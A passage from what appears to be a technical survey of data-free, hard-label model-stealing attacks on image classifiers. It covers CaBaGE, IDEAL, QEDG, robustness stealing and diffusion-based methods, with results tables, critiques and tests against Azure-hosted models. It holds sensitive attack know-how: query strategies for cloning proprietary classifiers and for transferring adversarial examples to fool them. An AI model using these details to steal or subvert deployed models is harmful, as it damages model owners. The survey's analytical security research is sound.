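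The idea comes from continual learning, which studies networks that learn from a changing stream of data and tend to forget what they learned earlier. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Experience Replay*, proposed a store that makes room for a new image by deleting one from the class with the most images. In a small test with six classes and room for twelve items, the mean squared deviation from the ideal of two items per class was 0.28 with their method and 1.64 with ordinary random storage.

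Buzzega and colleagues also preferred to delete images that the network had already learned well, and CaBaGE does the same within each class. It subtracts each image's latest training loss from the highest loss in its batch. The result is a weight that determines how likely the image is to be replaced when the store is full. If the three images in a batch have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, their weights are 1.9, 1.5 and 0, so the first is the most likely to be replaced and the third is kept for now.

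This preference for hard images can have had little effect on the attack's results with small query budgets, because the memory holds a million images, or 100,000 per class for a ten-class victim. With 25,000 or 100,000 queries, no class's store can overflow. With 250,000, a store overflows only if the victim puts more than 40% of the images into one class. At 8 million queries the stores do overflow, but the ablations add class balance and the preference for hard images together, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference.

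### When the attacker doesn't know the number of classes

Most attacks assume that the attacker knows how many classes the victim has and can give the clone one output for each. CaBaGE drops this assumption in all its hard-label experiments. Each time the victim returns a label the attacker hasn't seen before, the attacker adds an output to both clones, opens a new store in memory and reduces the other stores' share of the memory.

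The weight of the class-diversity loss changes too. With $K$ classes found so far, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{4}{10 + K}.$$

This gives 0.20 for ten classes and 0.036 for a hundred, very close to the 0.2 and 0.04 that Rosenthal and colleagues set by hand for DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MetaDFME, published a year after CaBaGE, still uses those fixed values.

*CaBaGE* says that the weight should increase with the number of classes, but its formula lowers it. The two are consistent if the weight is measured relative to the disagreement loss. DisGUIDE averages that loss over the classes, so its maximum size falls from 0.1 with ten classes to 0.01 with a hundred, while the maximum weighted diversity loss falls only from 0.46 to 0.17. If *CaBaGE* takes the same average, the maximum weighted diversity loss rises from about 5 to about 17 times the maximum size of the disagreement loss.

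*CaBaGE* presents its attack as the first to work without knowing the number of classes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* made the same claim a year earlier, with nearly the same solution. Dual Student has no diversity loss to reweight and no memory to divide, so it only has to add outputs to the clones.

Not knowing the number of classes lowers accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 in the Dual Student experiments, the only ones that measure this effect. CaBaGE has no matching run in which the attacker knows the number. Its hard-label comparisons with DisGUIDE put CaBaGE at a disadvantage because DisGUIDE is given the number from the start.

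Neither attack searches for undiscovered classes directly. CaBaGE's diversity loss, filter and memory all balance the classes found so far, so an attacker who has found nine of ten classes can have perfectly balanced batches and never see the tenth. The attacker finds it only if a generator happens to make an image that the victim labels as that class. That is probably easy with ten classes and millions of queries, but harder with many classes or a small query budget.

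### Which parts help

The ablation in *CaBaGE* covers 13 victims trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Budgets range from 25,000 to 250,000 queries, and each result is an average over nine runs. The baseline is DisGUIDE with twelve replayed batches per round instead of its usual three, to match CaBaGE. These are the results for seven of the victims:

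| Victim | DisGUIDE, 12 replays | With class memory | With eight generators too | With filter too (CaBaGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 11.35% | 48.58% | 54.32% | 54.94% |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 74.10% | 71.64% | 82.54% | 86.08% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 64.01% | 72.27% | 72.35% | 74.46% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 88.37% | 86.67% | 83.63% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 26.25% | 30.09% | 35.66% | 33.23% |
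| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 22.04% | 28.78% | 28.25% | 26.34% |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 38.94% | 27.13% | 39.57% | 35.53% |

At a p-value threshold of 0.05 for each victim, the full attack did significantly better than the baseline on ten of the 13 victims and significantly worse on one, the VGG-16 trained on SVHN. With a stricter threshold that corrects for running 13 tests, six of the gains and the one loss remain significant.

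The largest gain is on the MNIST MLP, a simple network without convolutional layers. The baseline reached 11.35% accuracy in every run, which is the share of ones in MNIST's test set, so its clones had evidently collapsed to predicting "1" for every image. The class memory alone raised accuracy to 48.58%. Balanced replay can't help if the victim returns the same label for every query, so the victim must have returned other digits at least occasionally. In the baseline, those labels were probably too rare to have any effect.

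FashionMNIST's MLP shows a similar jump, from 42.28% to 72.80%. For the other eleven victims, the memory raised accuracy by less than one point on average, and on the ImageNet subset's VGG-16 it lowered accuracy by almost twelve points. The memory is best seen as protection against collapse, which matters much for only some victims.

The extra generators are the most consistent improvement. Adding them raised average accuracy for 10 of the 13 victims, and the mean gain across all 13 was 3.4 points. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because CaBaGE counts the additional generator updates as part of this component.

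*CaBaGE* concludes that each of the three parts improves accuracy, but the evidence for the filter is weak. Adding it raised accuracy for seven victims and lowered it for six, including both CIFAR-10 victims, and the average change was slightly negative. The filter did make results more consistent across runs, narrowing the confidence intervals for ten of the 13 victims. This helps explain how the number of significant gains could rise from eight to ten even though average accuracy did not improve. More consistent results are still useful to an attacker who can make only one attempt and can't measure the outcome.

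The loss on SVHN's VGG-16 is harder to explain. The memory and the generators each lowered accuracy, the generators by more. In a separate experiment, additional replay hurt accuracy on this victim with either type of memory. DisGUIDE's results point the other way, with only 79.96% in the main results, which used three replayed batches, and 88.37% in the ablation, which used twelve. CaBaGE therefore beats DisGUIDE's default version on this victim but not the version with more replay. An attacker without test images could not tell which version to choose.

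### Results on CIFAR-10

*CaBaGE* reports results for two very different budgets:

| Queries | Victim | Clone | Victim's accuracy | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 95.54% | 87.93% | 89.28% |
| 250,000 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | 93.85% | 18.05% | 26.03% |
| 250,000 | AlexNet | AlexNet | 84.76% | 24.73% | 33.35% |

At 8 million queries, CaBaGE gained 1.35 points over DisGUIDE, less than the ±1.74 uncertainty in DisGUIDE's result. CaBaGE replays twelve batches per round, while DisGUIDE's published result used three, so some of the gain may come from extra training on old images. Agreement with the victim rose by a similar amount, from 89.38% in a rerun of DisGUIDE to 90.98%.

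CaBaGE first reached DisGUIDE's final accuracy of 87.93% after an average of 6.32 million queries, 21% fewer than DisGUIDE's full budget. This comparison overstates the saving because DisGUIDE's accuracy fluctuates. Its best value during a run averaged 88.94%, so DisGUIDE must often have passed 87.93% before its budget ran out.

With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's lead is larger, but neither attack produces a usable clone. CaBaGE's clone of the ResNet-34 is wrong on almost three quarters of the test images, even though it shares the victim's architecture, which a real attacker might not know. The budget allows only 1,000 rounds of 250 queries, and all eight generators start from random weights. Balancing the classes does little to make the images more informative when the generators have had so little training.

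Nguyen and colleagues compare MetaDFME with DisGUIDE and DFME but not with CaBaGE. They still draw replayed images at random from a single memory. MetaDFME stabilizes the generator and CaBaGE balances what the clones learn from, so the two methods could be combined. The published CIFAR-10 results can't show which method is better because the budgets and the scaling of the victims' inputs differ.

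### Victims trained on unbalanced classes

CaBaGE aims for equal numbers of every class, which suits balanced test datasets like CIFAR-10. Many real classifiers learn from very unequal classes. In medical screening, for instance, healthy scans may far outnumber diseased ones. *CaBaGE* lists stealing from such victims as an open question.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a victim on a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 3,200 images in the smallest class and 5,000 in the largest. Their attack, which also aims for balanced classes, reached 78.3% accuracy with soft labels, slightly better than 77.6% for DFME and 76.6% for the soft-label version of DFMS. All three did about ten points worse than against the balanced victim, but the unbalanced victim may have been less accurate itself. SVHN's classes are also unequal, and CaBaGE did better there against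 two victims and worse against one, but SVHN's digits are easy to copy.

If one class is a hundred times as common as the other, the victim may assign so few generated images to the rare class that the attacker has almost nothing to put in that class's memory. If the attacker does find enough, the clone learns from equal numbers of both classes and may predict the rare one too often on real images. Accuracy would be a poor measure of success in either case, because a clone that always predicts "healthy" would be right 99% of the time.

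## IDEAL and QEDG: attacks designed for small query budgets

With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's better CIFAR-10 clone classified only a third of the test images correctly. IDEAL and QEDG are designed to train more accurate clones with that many queries or fewer. Each trains a single clone, so the attacker can't use disagreement between clones to guide the generator and has to rely on one clone's predictions.

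### IDEAL: one query per image

Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, keep the victim out of the generator's training altogether. Each round has five steps:

1. Give the generator new random weights.
2. Draw a batch of random vectors and pick a random target class for each.
3. Train the generator for a few steps, so that the clone tends to put each image in its target class.
4. Send one batch of the generator's images to the victim, each image once.
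5. Train the clone on the victim's labels.

Only step 4 queries the victim, so the total number of queries is the batch size times the number of rounds. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 rounds of 250 images take 250,000 queries.

In step 3 the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log C_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \log a_k ,$$

where $C_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the clone's probability for the target class of image $x_i$, and $a_k$ is its average probability for class $k$ over the batch. The first term rewards images that the clone classifies confidently. The second is the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL divided by the number of classes, with $\lambda = 5$.

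Zhang and colleagues report that IDEAL's clone reached 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.85% for the victim. However, IDEAL's code sends more queries than the paper counts, and a corrected rerun in *CaBaGe* reached only 20.40%. The ablations are still informative because they compare versions of the same attack. Accuracy fell to 62.68% without the class-diversity loss and to 55.32% when the generator kept its weights from round to round. A new generator each round probably makes different images from the last one, which adds variety. Without the classification loss, the clone stayed at 10.68%, close to random guessing.

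The number of generator steps per round also matters a great deal:

| Generator steps per round | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 30.25% | 57.56% | 68.82% | 62.45% | 58.69% |

The images are still poor after three steps, and by 50 they fit the clone too well. At 50 steps, the clone classified 100% of its generated training images correctly, compared with 63.78% at ten steps, but it did worse on real photographs.

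### Why confident images can waste queries

Pei and colleagues object to this kind of generator. If the attacker makes images that the clone already classifies confidently, the victim will often return the same label, and the clone learns almost nothing from the query.

Suppose the clone gives an image a probability of 0.98 for cat. If the victim also returns "cat", the cross-entropy loss is only 0.02. The image is useful only if the victim returns a different label, in which case the loss is very large. If the clone had instead given 0.40 to cat and 0.35 to dog, the loss would be 0.92 for the label "cat" and 1.05 for "dog", so the clone would learn something from either label.

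The objection therefore depends on how often the victim disagrees, and IDEAL's own figures suggest that this varies with the number of generator steps. At 50 steps the clone fits every label, as Pei and colleagues would predict, but at ten steps it still gets more than a third wrong. The objection is thus strongest against a generator that has trained for too long. In another test, on SVHN, a model trained on IDEAL's images without the victim's labels reached 22.64%, while the clone trained with them reached 87.65%, so the labels must have added a lot of information.

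*Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) already dealt with part of the problem in a related attack, DFTA. When training the clone, DFTA gives extra weight to images on which the clone and victim disagree. This makes better use of those images but doesn't make the generator produce more of them.

### QEDG's flattening and spreading losses

QEDG, the attack that Pei and colleagues propose, keeps IDEAL's classification loss and adds two others. The *flattening loss*, which they call a harmony loss, is the variance of the clone's outputs across the classes:

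$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flat}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(C_k(x_i) - \bar{C}(x_i)\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar{C}(x_i)$ is the mean output for image $x_i$, or $1/K$ if the outputs are probabilities. For ten classes, the variance is 0.09 when the clone is certain of one class, 0.04 when two classes tie at 50%, and 0 when all ten tie. Minimising it pushes images towards the clone's decision boundary, where the victim is more likely to disagree.

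Taken alone, the flattening loss has its minimum at the junction where all the classes meet, so the images could crowd together there and leave most of the boundary unexplored. The *spreading loss* counters this by rewarding distance between images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Pei and colleagues say they use cosine similarity for $d$. With the minus sign, that would reward identical images, so they presumably mean one minus the similarity. The generator minimises the classification loss plus 5 times the flattening loss plus 0.7 times the spreading loss. They chose these weights on MNIST to keep all three losses at a similar size.

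If the flattening loss works on probabilities, a weight of 5 is too small to make a tie the best outcome. Without the spreading loss, the total loss is $0 + 5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ for an image that the clone puts in its target class with certainty, and $0.69 + 5 \times 0.04 = 0.89$ for an image on which the target class ties with one other. In that case, the flattening loss slows the generator's progress towards confident images but doesn't reverse it, and the number of generator steps still matters. If the flattening loss works on the clone's raw scores instead, the variance has no upper limit and the loss could be much stronger.

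### Reusing a label for flipped and rotated copies

QEDG also tries to get more than one training example from each query. The attacker keeps a replay memory and, after each new batch, goes through all of it without querying the victim again. If the clone agrees with an image's stored label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains the clone on the copy with the same label. If the clone disagrees, the attacker trains it on the original image and multiplies the loss by 5.

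Reusing an image's label for a slightly altered copy is safe only if the victim would give the copy the same label. Pei and colleagues reason that an image on which the victim and substitute models agree probably lies far from the victim's decision boundary, so a small change won't move it across. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by sending copies to the victim, and found that most labels stayed the same.

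But both models can agree on an image that is close to the boundary. When two classes are almost tied, both models may pick the same one by luck, and the flattening loss is meant to produce such images. Some transformations also change what an image shows. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, even if both models classify the original confidently. An attacker could use a few hundred queries on transformed copies to find out which transformations leave the victim's labels unchanged.

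The store itself may save as many queries as the copies do. With batches of 256, a budget of 30,000 queries lasts about 117 rounds. If the clone trains on the whole store in every round, as the published algorithm specifies, it uses each image 59 times on average, in original or altered form, compared with about four times in DisGUIDE.

### Results with ten classes

Pei and colleagues used a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 clone. They gave the older attacks larger budgets and still obtained a better CIFAR-10 clone with QEDG:

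| Attack | Queries | Clone's accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 250,000 | 11.92% | 0.022 |
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35% | 0.029 |
| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% | 0.275 |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% | 0.340 |
| QEDG | 30,000 | 43.86% | 0.395 |

On easier datasets, QEDG reached 80.24% on MNIST and 54.95% on FashionMNIST with 5,000 queries each, and 66.58% on SVHN with 30,000. On CIFAR-100, it reached 22.32% with 200,000. The comparison leaves out DisGUIDE and CaBaGE. QEDG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above CaBaGE's 26.03% with 250,000 queries, but the two experiments used different victims and clones. QEDG's CIFAR-10 clone also misclassifies 56% of images, so it is of little use to someone who wants a working classifier.

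The last column is a corrected measure of agreement. Two models that guess at random among ten classes agree on about 10% of images, and Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of images on which the models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The paper's text swaps the two names, calling $p_o$ the accidental agreement, although it describes correctly how to calculate each number. If QEDG's clone agrees with the victim on 45.5% of test images and would agree on 10% by chance, then

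$$\kappa = \frac{0.455 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 0.394,$$

which is almost exactly the reported score. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Medical researchers use kappa to compare diagnoses, and one strict scale, described in *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, rates 0.21 to 0.39 as "minimal" agreement and 0.40 to 0.59 as "weak".

On CIFAR-10, kappa adds little to plain agreement. An accurate victim assigns about a tenth of the test images to each class, so $p_e$ is close to 0.1 whatever the clone predicts. Kappa matters more when classes are unequal, as in SVHN, where a clone can often agree with the victim just by favouring the most common digit.

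### Which parts of QEDG help

The ablation on CIFAR-10 gives a weaker case for images near the boundary than the paper's argument suggests:

| Parts in use | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flattening loss only | 23.1% |
| Reused labels only | 31.9% |
| Spreading loss only | 40.8% |
| Flattening and reused labels | 31.2% |
| Flattening and spreading | 38.8% |
| Spreading and reused labels | 41.9% |
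| All three | 43.8% |

The spreading loss alone comes within three points of the full attack's accuracy. Adding the flattening loss lowers accuracy by two points when combined with spreading alone, and slightly when combined with reused labels alone. Flattening helps only when both other parts are present, adding 1.9 points. Pei and colleagues attribute the poor result of flattening alone to the crowding at the junction. The paper gives no error margins for these runs, so gains and losses of about two points may be noise, but the variety of the images clearly matters more than their closeness to the boundary.

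Pei and colleagues also prove a bound for a victim that sometimes returns wrong labels, as some defences do. Suppose an attack needs $q$ queries when every answer is right. If the victim errs with probability of at most $\phi < 1/2$ on any image, the attacker needs

$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\phi)^2}\, q \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\delta$ sets the acceptable risk of failure. With $q = 30{,}000$, $\phi = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5 million, or 166 times as many. The proof assumes that the attacker repeats each query and takes the majority answer. This fails if the victim makes the same mistake every time, which a provider can easily arrange.

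### Tests on Microsoft Azure

To test QEDG on a remotely hosted model, Pei and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on Microsoft's Custom Vision service and copied it through the service's interface. They used only the labels, not the probabilities the service also returns. With 20,000 queries, QEDG's clone was about as accurate as DFTA's with 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an MNIST model on Azure, and report over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries. This is puzzling because Zhang, Li and colleagues, who followed the same DaST setup and used the example model from an Azure tutorial, give that model's own accuracy as 91.80%. Either the two victims differed or the 98% measures something else, such as agreement with the victim.

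These tests show that the attacks work through a commercial interface on models whose architecture is unknown. They are weak evidence about commercial classifiers, because the victims were trained only on handwritten digits, the easiest of the standard tasks. A company's own model would usually classify harder images into less familiar classes.

### Adversarial examples from weak clones

A clone with low accuracy can still help an attacker fool the victim. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate model stealing, defines *transferability* as the share of adversarial examples made on the clone that also fool the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim returns a class the attacker chose in advance.

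Pei and colleagues measured both kinds on CIFAR-10. For the untargeted attacks, they altered only images the victim classified correctly. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255 of its range, about an eighth. FGSM makes the whole change in one step along the clone's gradient, and BIM makes it in several smaller steps.

| Source of the clone | Clone's accuracy | Untargeted, FGSM | Untargeted, BIM | Targeted, BIM |
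|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 11.92% | 58.61% | 43.48% | 10.22% |
| DFME | 12.35% | 59.76% | 48.99% | 10.27% |
| IDEAL | 33.88% | 68.24% | 70.58% | 30.49% |
| DFTA | 39.45% | 71.82% | 75.97% | 29.96% |
| QEDG | 43.86% | 72.95% | 76.51% | 31.88% |

(The targeted results for DaST and DFME list a budget of 1 million queries instead of 250,000.)

DaST's clone is barely better than random guessing, yet its FGSM images fool the victim 58.61% of the time. This is probably mostly due to the size of the change, since 32/255 is large enough by itself to make a classifier mislabel many small photographs. The experiment didn't test random changes of the same size. QEDG's success rate of 72.95% is only 14 points higher than DaST's.

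The targeted results are more informative. If an altered image were assigned one of the nine wrong classes at random, it would match the target about 11% of the time. DaST and DFME do no better. IDEAL, DFTA and QEDG succeed about three times as often, so their clones have learned which changes move an image towards a particular class, even though they misclassify most real images.

MNIST is a better test of whether adversarial examples transfer from the clone to the victim, because large pixel changes alone rarely fool an MNIST victim. With changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, examples made on DaST's clone, which had 11.62% accuracy, fooled the victim 12.40% of the time with FGSM and 5.68% with projected gradient descent. Examples made on QEDG's clone, which was trained with 5,000 queries, fooled it 41.37% and 50.21% of the time, respectively.

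A weak clone can be enough partly because the attacker already has an image that the victim classifies correctly. The clone only has to respond to small changes in that image in roughly the same way as the victim, and doesn't have to classify it correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues found even larger gaps between a clone's accuracy and how often its adversarial examples fool the victim. With 60,000 queries on CIFAR-10, DFTA's clone had 61.9% accuracy and its examples fooled the victim 98.0% of the time, with changes of at most 8/255. With far more queries, a DFME clone had 43.9% accuracy and its examples fooled the victim 97.8% of the time.

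DFTA did much worse in Pei and colleagues' experiments, where it reached 75.97% with the same BIM method and changes four times as large. The victim, the budget and the clone's training can all affect the success rate, so a result from one paper is weak evidence of how the same attack would do in another.

### Copying a victim's robustness

Some providers protect their classifiers with *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples until the classifier resists many of them. This takes a lot of computation, so the robustness is worth stealing, but ordinary clones don't acquire it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues designed the attack in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* to copy both accuracy and robustness from top-1 labels.

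Their generator resembles IDEAL's. It uses the clone's classification loss and a class-diversity loss, trains for ten steps per round, and adds one batch of images to a store. The difference lies in what the attacker sends to the victim. In each of 500 training steps per round, the attacker draws a batch from the store, crops, flips or rotates the images and adds noise, and then alters them to increase the entropy of the clone's predictions:

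$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(C(x))\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

After ten such changes with $\alpha = 0.03$, the attacker queries the victim with the altered images and trains the clone on the answers. Raising the entropy makes the clone less certain, so the queries move towards its decision boundaries. This helps with robustness because a robust classifier's boundaries lie at a distance from natural images, and a clone with the same boundaries has the same distance.

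BEST, an earlier robustness-stealing attack that needs proxy images, instead moves each image towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this gathers the images where all the classes meet, the same problem QEDG's spreading loss addresses. In a toy example with four classes in two dimensions, BEST's points gathered there, while the high-entropy points spread out along the class boundaries.

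As printed, however, the two methods follow the same gradient. BEST minimises the KL divergence from the clone's probabilities to equal ones, which is $\log K - H(p)$, so lowering it raises the entropy. The toy result makes sense if the code computes the divergence in the opposite direction. On an image where cat and dog tie and the other eight classes have a probability of 0.001 each, the reversed divergence pushes up the score of each small class about 16 times as hard as the entropy does, which drives the image away from the cat–dog boundary towards the junction.

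Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 victim, using ResNet-18 for both models. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and limited each pixel's change to 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone, high-entropy queries | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Clone, BEST's queries with generated images | 74.24% | 34.41% |
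| Clone, adversarial training on generated images | 36.15% | 11.43% |

The clone loses 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy and 8.4 points of robustness. Simply applying adversarial training to the clone works far worse, so most of the robustness seems to come from the victim's labels.

It also makes the clone a better source of adversarial examples against a robust victim, which is much harder to fool than the victims in the QEDG experiments. With changes of up to 8/255, examples from this clone fooled the victim 24.59% of the time, compared with 14.52% for examples from a DFMS-HL clone. Even an attacker with access to the victim's own gradients succeeded only 31.25% of the time.

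The attack uses 38.4 million queries, from 300 rounds of 500 batches with 256 images each. Wang and Luan describe it as reusing its images to reduce costs, but the reuse saves only generator training. The store ends up with 76,800 images, and the attacker queries the victim with about 500 altered versions of each. QEDG's copies, which are not sent to the victim, would not be a safe substitute, because these queries lie near the boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the victim's answer.

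Halving the budget to 19.2 million queries lowered ordinary accuracy to between 73.81% and 75.79% and robust accuracy to between 34.73% and 36.42%, depending on whether the attacker cut the rounds, the steps or the batch size. Cutting the batch size lowered accuracy the least. When Pei and colleagues ran the attack with 1 million queries against their own CIFAR-10 victim, the clone reached 34.82% on ordinary images, nine points less than QEDG reached with 30,000 queries.

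## Pretrained diffusion models as the source of query images

QEDG, IDEAL and CaBaGE all train generators from random weights, so the first images are close to noise, but the attacker still uses queries to label them. A public text-to-image model can draw a recognisable cat before the attacker sends any queries. One attack that uses such a model reaches over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, although most of that accuracy does not come from the victim.

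### Why an untrained generator wastes its early queries

The generator and the clone both start with random weights. The clone learns little about photographs from the victim's labels for noise images, and so provides poor guidance for training the generator. It can therefore take a great many queries before either network helps much in training the other.

A small query budget runs out before the generator learns to produce useful images. DisGUIDE uses 256 queries for each generator update, so 5,000 queries allow about 20 updates. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, ran DisGUIDE with this budget on CIFAR-10. The generator's loss fell from 5.5 to 4.8 and then oscillated, the images still looked like noise, and the clone reached 12.57% accuracy.

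A classifier assigns every possible image to some class, so it has decision boundaries among noise images too, but those boundaries reveal little about how it separates real cats from real dogs. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the "cold start" problem and attributes it, not quite correctly, to decision boundaries that are undefined for noise.

DFMS-HL wastes fewer queries by training its GAN on proxy images before it queries the victim. A downloaded diffusion model reduces this waste further because its developers have already trained it on far more images than most attackers could collect.

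### Latent diffusion models and QUDA

A *latent diffusion model* works on a compressed version of an image, its *latent*, instead of the pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the public model behind the attacks below, the latent of a 512 × 512 image has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 pixel values. During training, a network learns to remove noise added to the latents of captioned images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little at a time guided by a text prompt, and passes the result to a decoder that turns it into pixels.

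*QUDA* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already used a pretrained generator in its attack. Wang and Luan describe the method as combining a weak generative prior with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists the stolen model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.3% after 100,000 queries, compared with 81.74% for the victim. The attacker saw probabilities, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the attack would work with hard labels.

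### Class names as prompts

Shi and colleagues use Stable Diffusion in a very simple way:

1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a church", and have Stable Diffusion make 200,000 images. Shrink them to the size of the victim's images.
2. Train the clone on these images, with the class named in each prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
3. Pick equal numbers of images from each class, send each one to the victim once, and train the clone further on the victim's labels.

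The attacker has to know the names of the classes, and the names have to describe what the pictures show. A label such as "cat" gives the attacker a usable prompt, unlike "class 7" or "grade B".

The tests cover CIFAR-10 and four ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with images of 256 × 256 pixels. These are the results for a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 clone:

| Dataset | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
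|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.52% | 62.36% |
| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.82% | 64.14% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47% | 73.64% |

Thirty queries are three per class. Each label provides at most 3.3 bits, so the victim's answers contain at most 100 bits in total. These are too few to be the main reason that a clone correctly classifies almost three quarters of the test images.

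The CIFAR-10 results show where the accuracy comes from. Shi and colleagues report 80.6% before the first query, so 5,000 labels add about one point. With 200,000 queries the clone reaches 87.86%, almost the same as DisGUIDE after 8 million. (One passage in the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which contradicts its own tables.)

Hard labels add little at first because they mostly repeat the prompt. If the attacker asks Stable Diffusion for a cat and the victim also labels the image a cat, the clone learns nothing new from the label. Soft labels still add detail in such cases, and with 5,000 of them the clone reached 88.8%.

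Before step 3, the "clone" is an ordinary classifier trained on synthetic pictures and contains nothing taken from the victim. Shi and colleagues report the finished clone's accuracy but not its agreement with the victim, so it is hard to tell how closely the two models resemble each other. One of their observations suggests that a clone can become more accurate without becoming more like the victim. During step 2, the clone's adversarial examples fooled the victim most often within the first five epochs and less often after that, although the clone's accuracy kept rising.

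The ablation without step 2 better shows how useful the queries are. The clone still reached 47.9% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, slightly more than QEDG's 43.86% with 30,000, so the diffusion images make better queries than images from a generator trained from scratch.

### The clone's own head start

Oliynyk and colleagues ran a similar hard-label test on CIFAR-10, also with Stable Diffusion images and a ResNet-34 victim of almost the same accuracy (93.61%). They tried clones that had already trained on ImageNet's photographs and clones that had not. Together, the two papers show how much the clone's starting point matters when the attacker has 5,000 queries:

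| Experiment | Clone before the first query | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained on 200,000 prompted images | 81.51% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 69.44% |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-18, untrained | 47.9% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | SimpleNet (a small network), untrained | 37.50% |

Oliynyk and colleagues call their attack data-free because the queries are artificial, but the clone has already learned from real data in ImageNet, including labelled photographs of dogs, birds and lorries.

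The ImageNet-trained clone's accuracy rose slowly with more queries, from 66.06% after 1,000 to 77.10% after 45,000. Choosing the images by active learning, which favours those near the clone's decision boundary and spreads them out, raised accuracy at 10,000 queries from 73.72% to 78.51%.

The synthetic images themselves seem to limit the clone's performance. The same kind of clone reached 82.19% with 5,000 real photographs of the same ten classes from another dataset, CINIC-10. Stable Diffusion tends to produce similar images. The prompt "bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to list families of birds. An attacker may not notice the problem, because the clone that scored 69.44% on real test images scored 95.74% on synthetic images held back from training.

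### DiMEx searches the latent space

Thesia and Suthar try to choose better images instead of taking whatever a prompt produces. They look for images about which the victim is unsure, since these should lie near its decision boundaries. If $G$ turns a latent $z$ into an image and $H$ is the entropy of the victim's output, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; H\left(V(G(z))\right) .$$

The attacker can't follow a gradient through the victim, so DiMEx uses *Bayesian optimisation*. This method fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the entropy at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. Such models work badly with 16,384 variables, so DiMEx searches over a much shorter vector $\theta$ and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get a latent. Each round has five steps:

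1. Choose the $\theta$ that looks most promising, because the predicted entropy is high or very uncertain.
2. Compute the latent $z = A\theta$.
3. Add small random changes to $z$ to get a cloud of nearby latents, and turn them into images.
4. Send these images to the victim and store the labels.
5. Compute the entropy of the victim's output at the centre of the cloud, and update the Gaussian process with it.

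When the budget runs out, the attacker trains the clone on all the stored images. The cloud around an image near a boundary is meant to help with this training, because it can show which side of the boundary each class lies on, while the image alone gives only one label.

Thesia and Suthar don't give the size of the cloud, the strength of the random changes, the length of $\theta$ or the text prompt, all of which someone would need to repeat the attack. Their images for SVHN already resemble digits in the first iteration, which suggests that the prompt mentioned numbers and that the attacker has to know what the victim classifies. Step 5 also needs the victim's output for the centre of each cloud, which takes an extra query per cloud, although they write that they don't query that point.

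### DiMEx's results with ten classes

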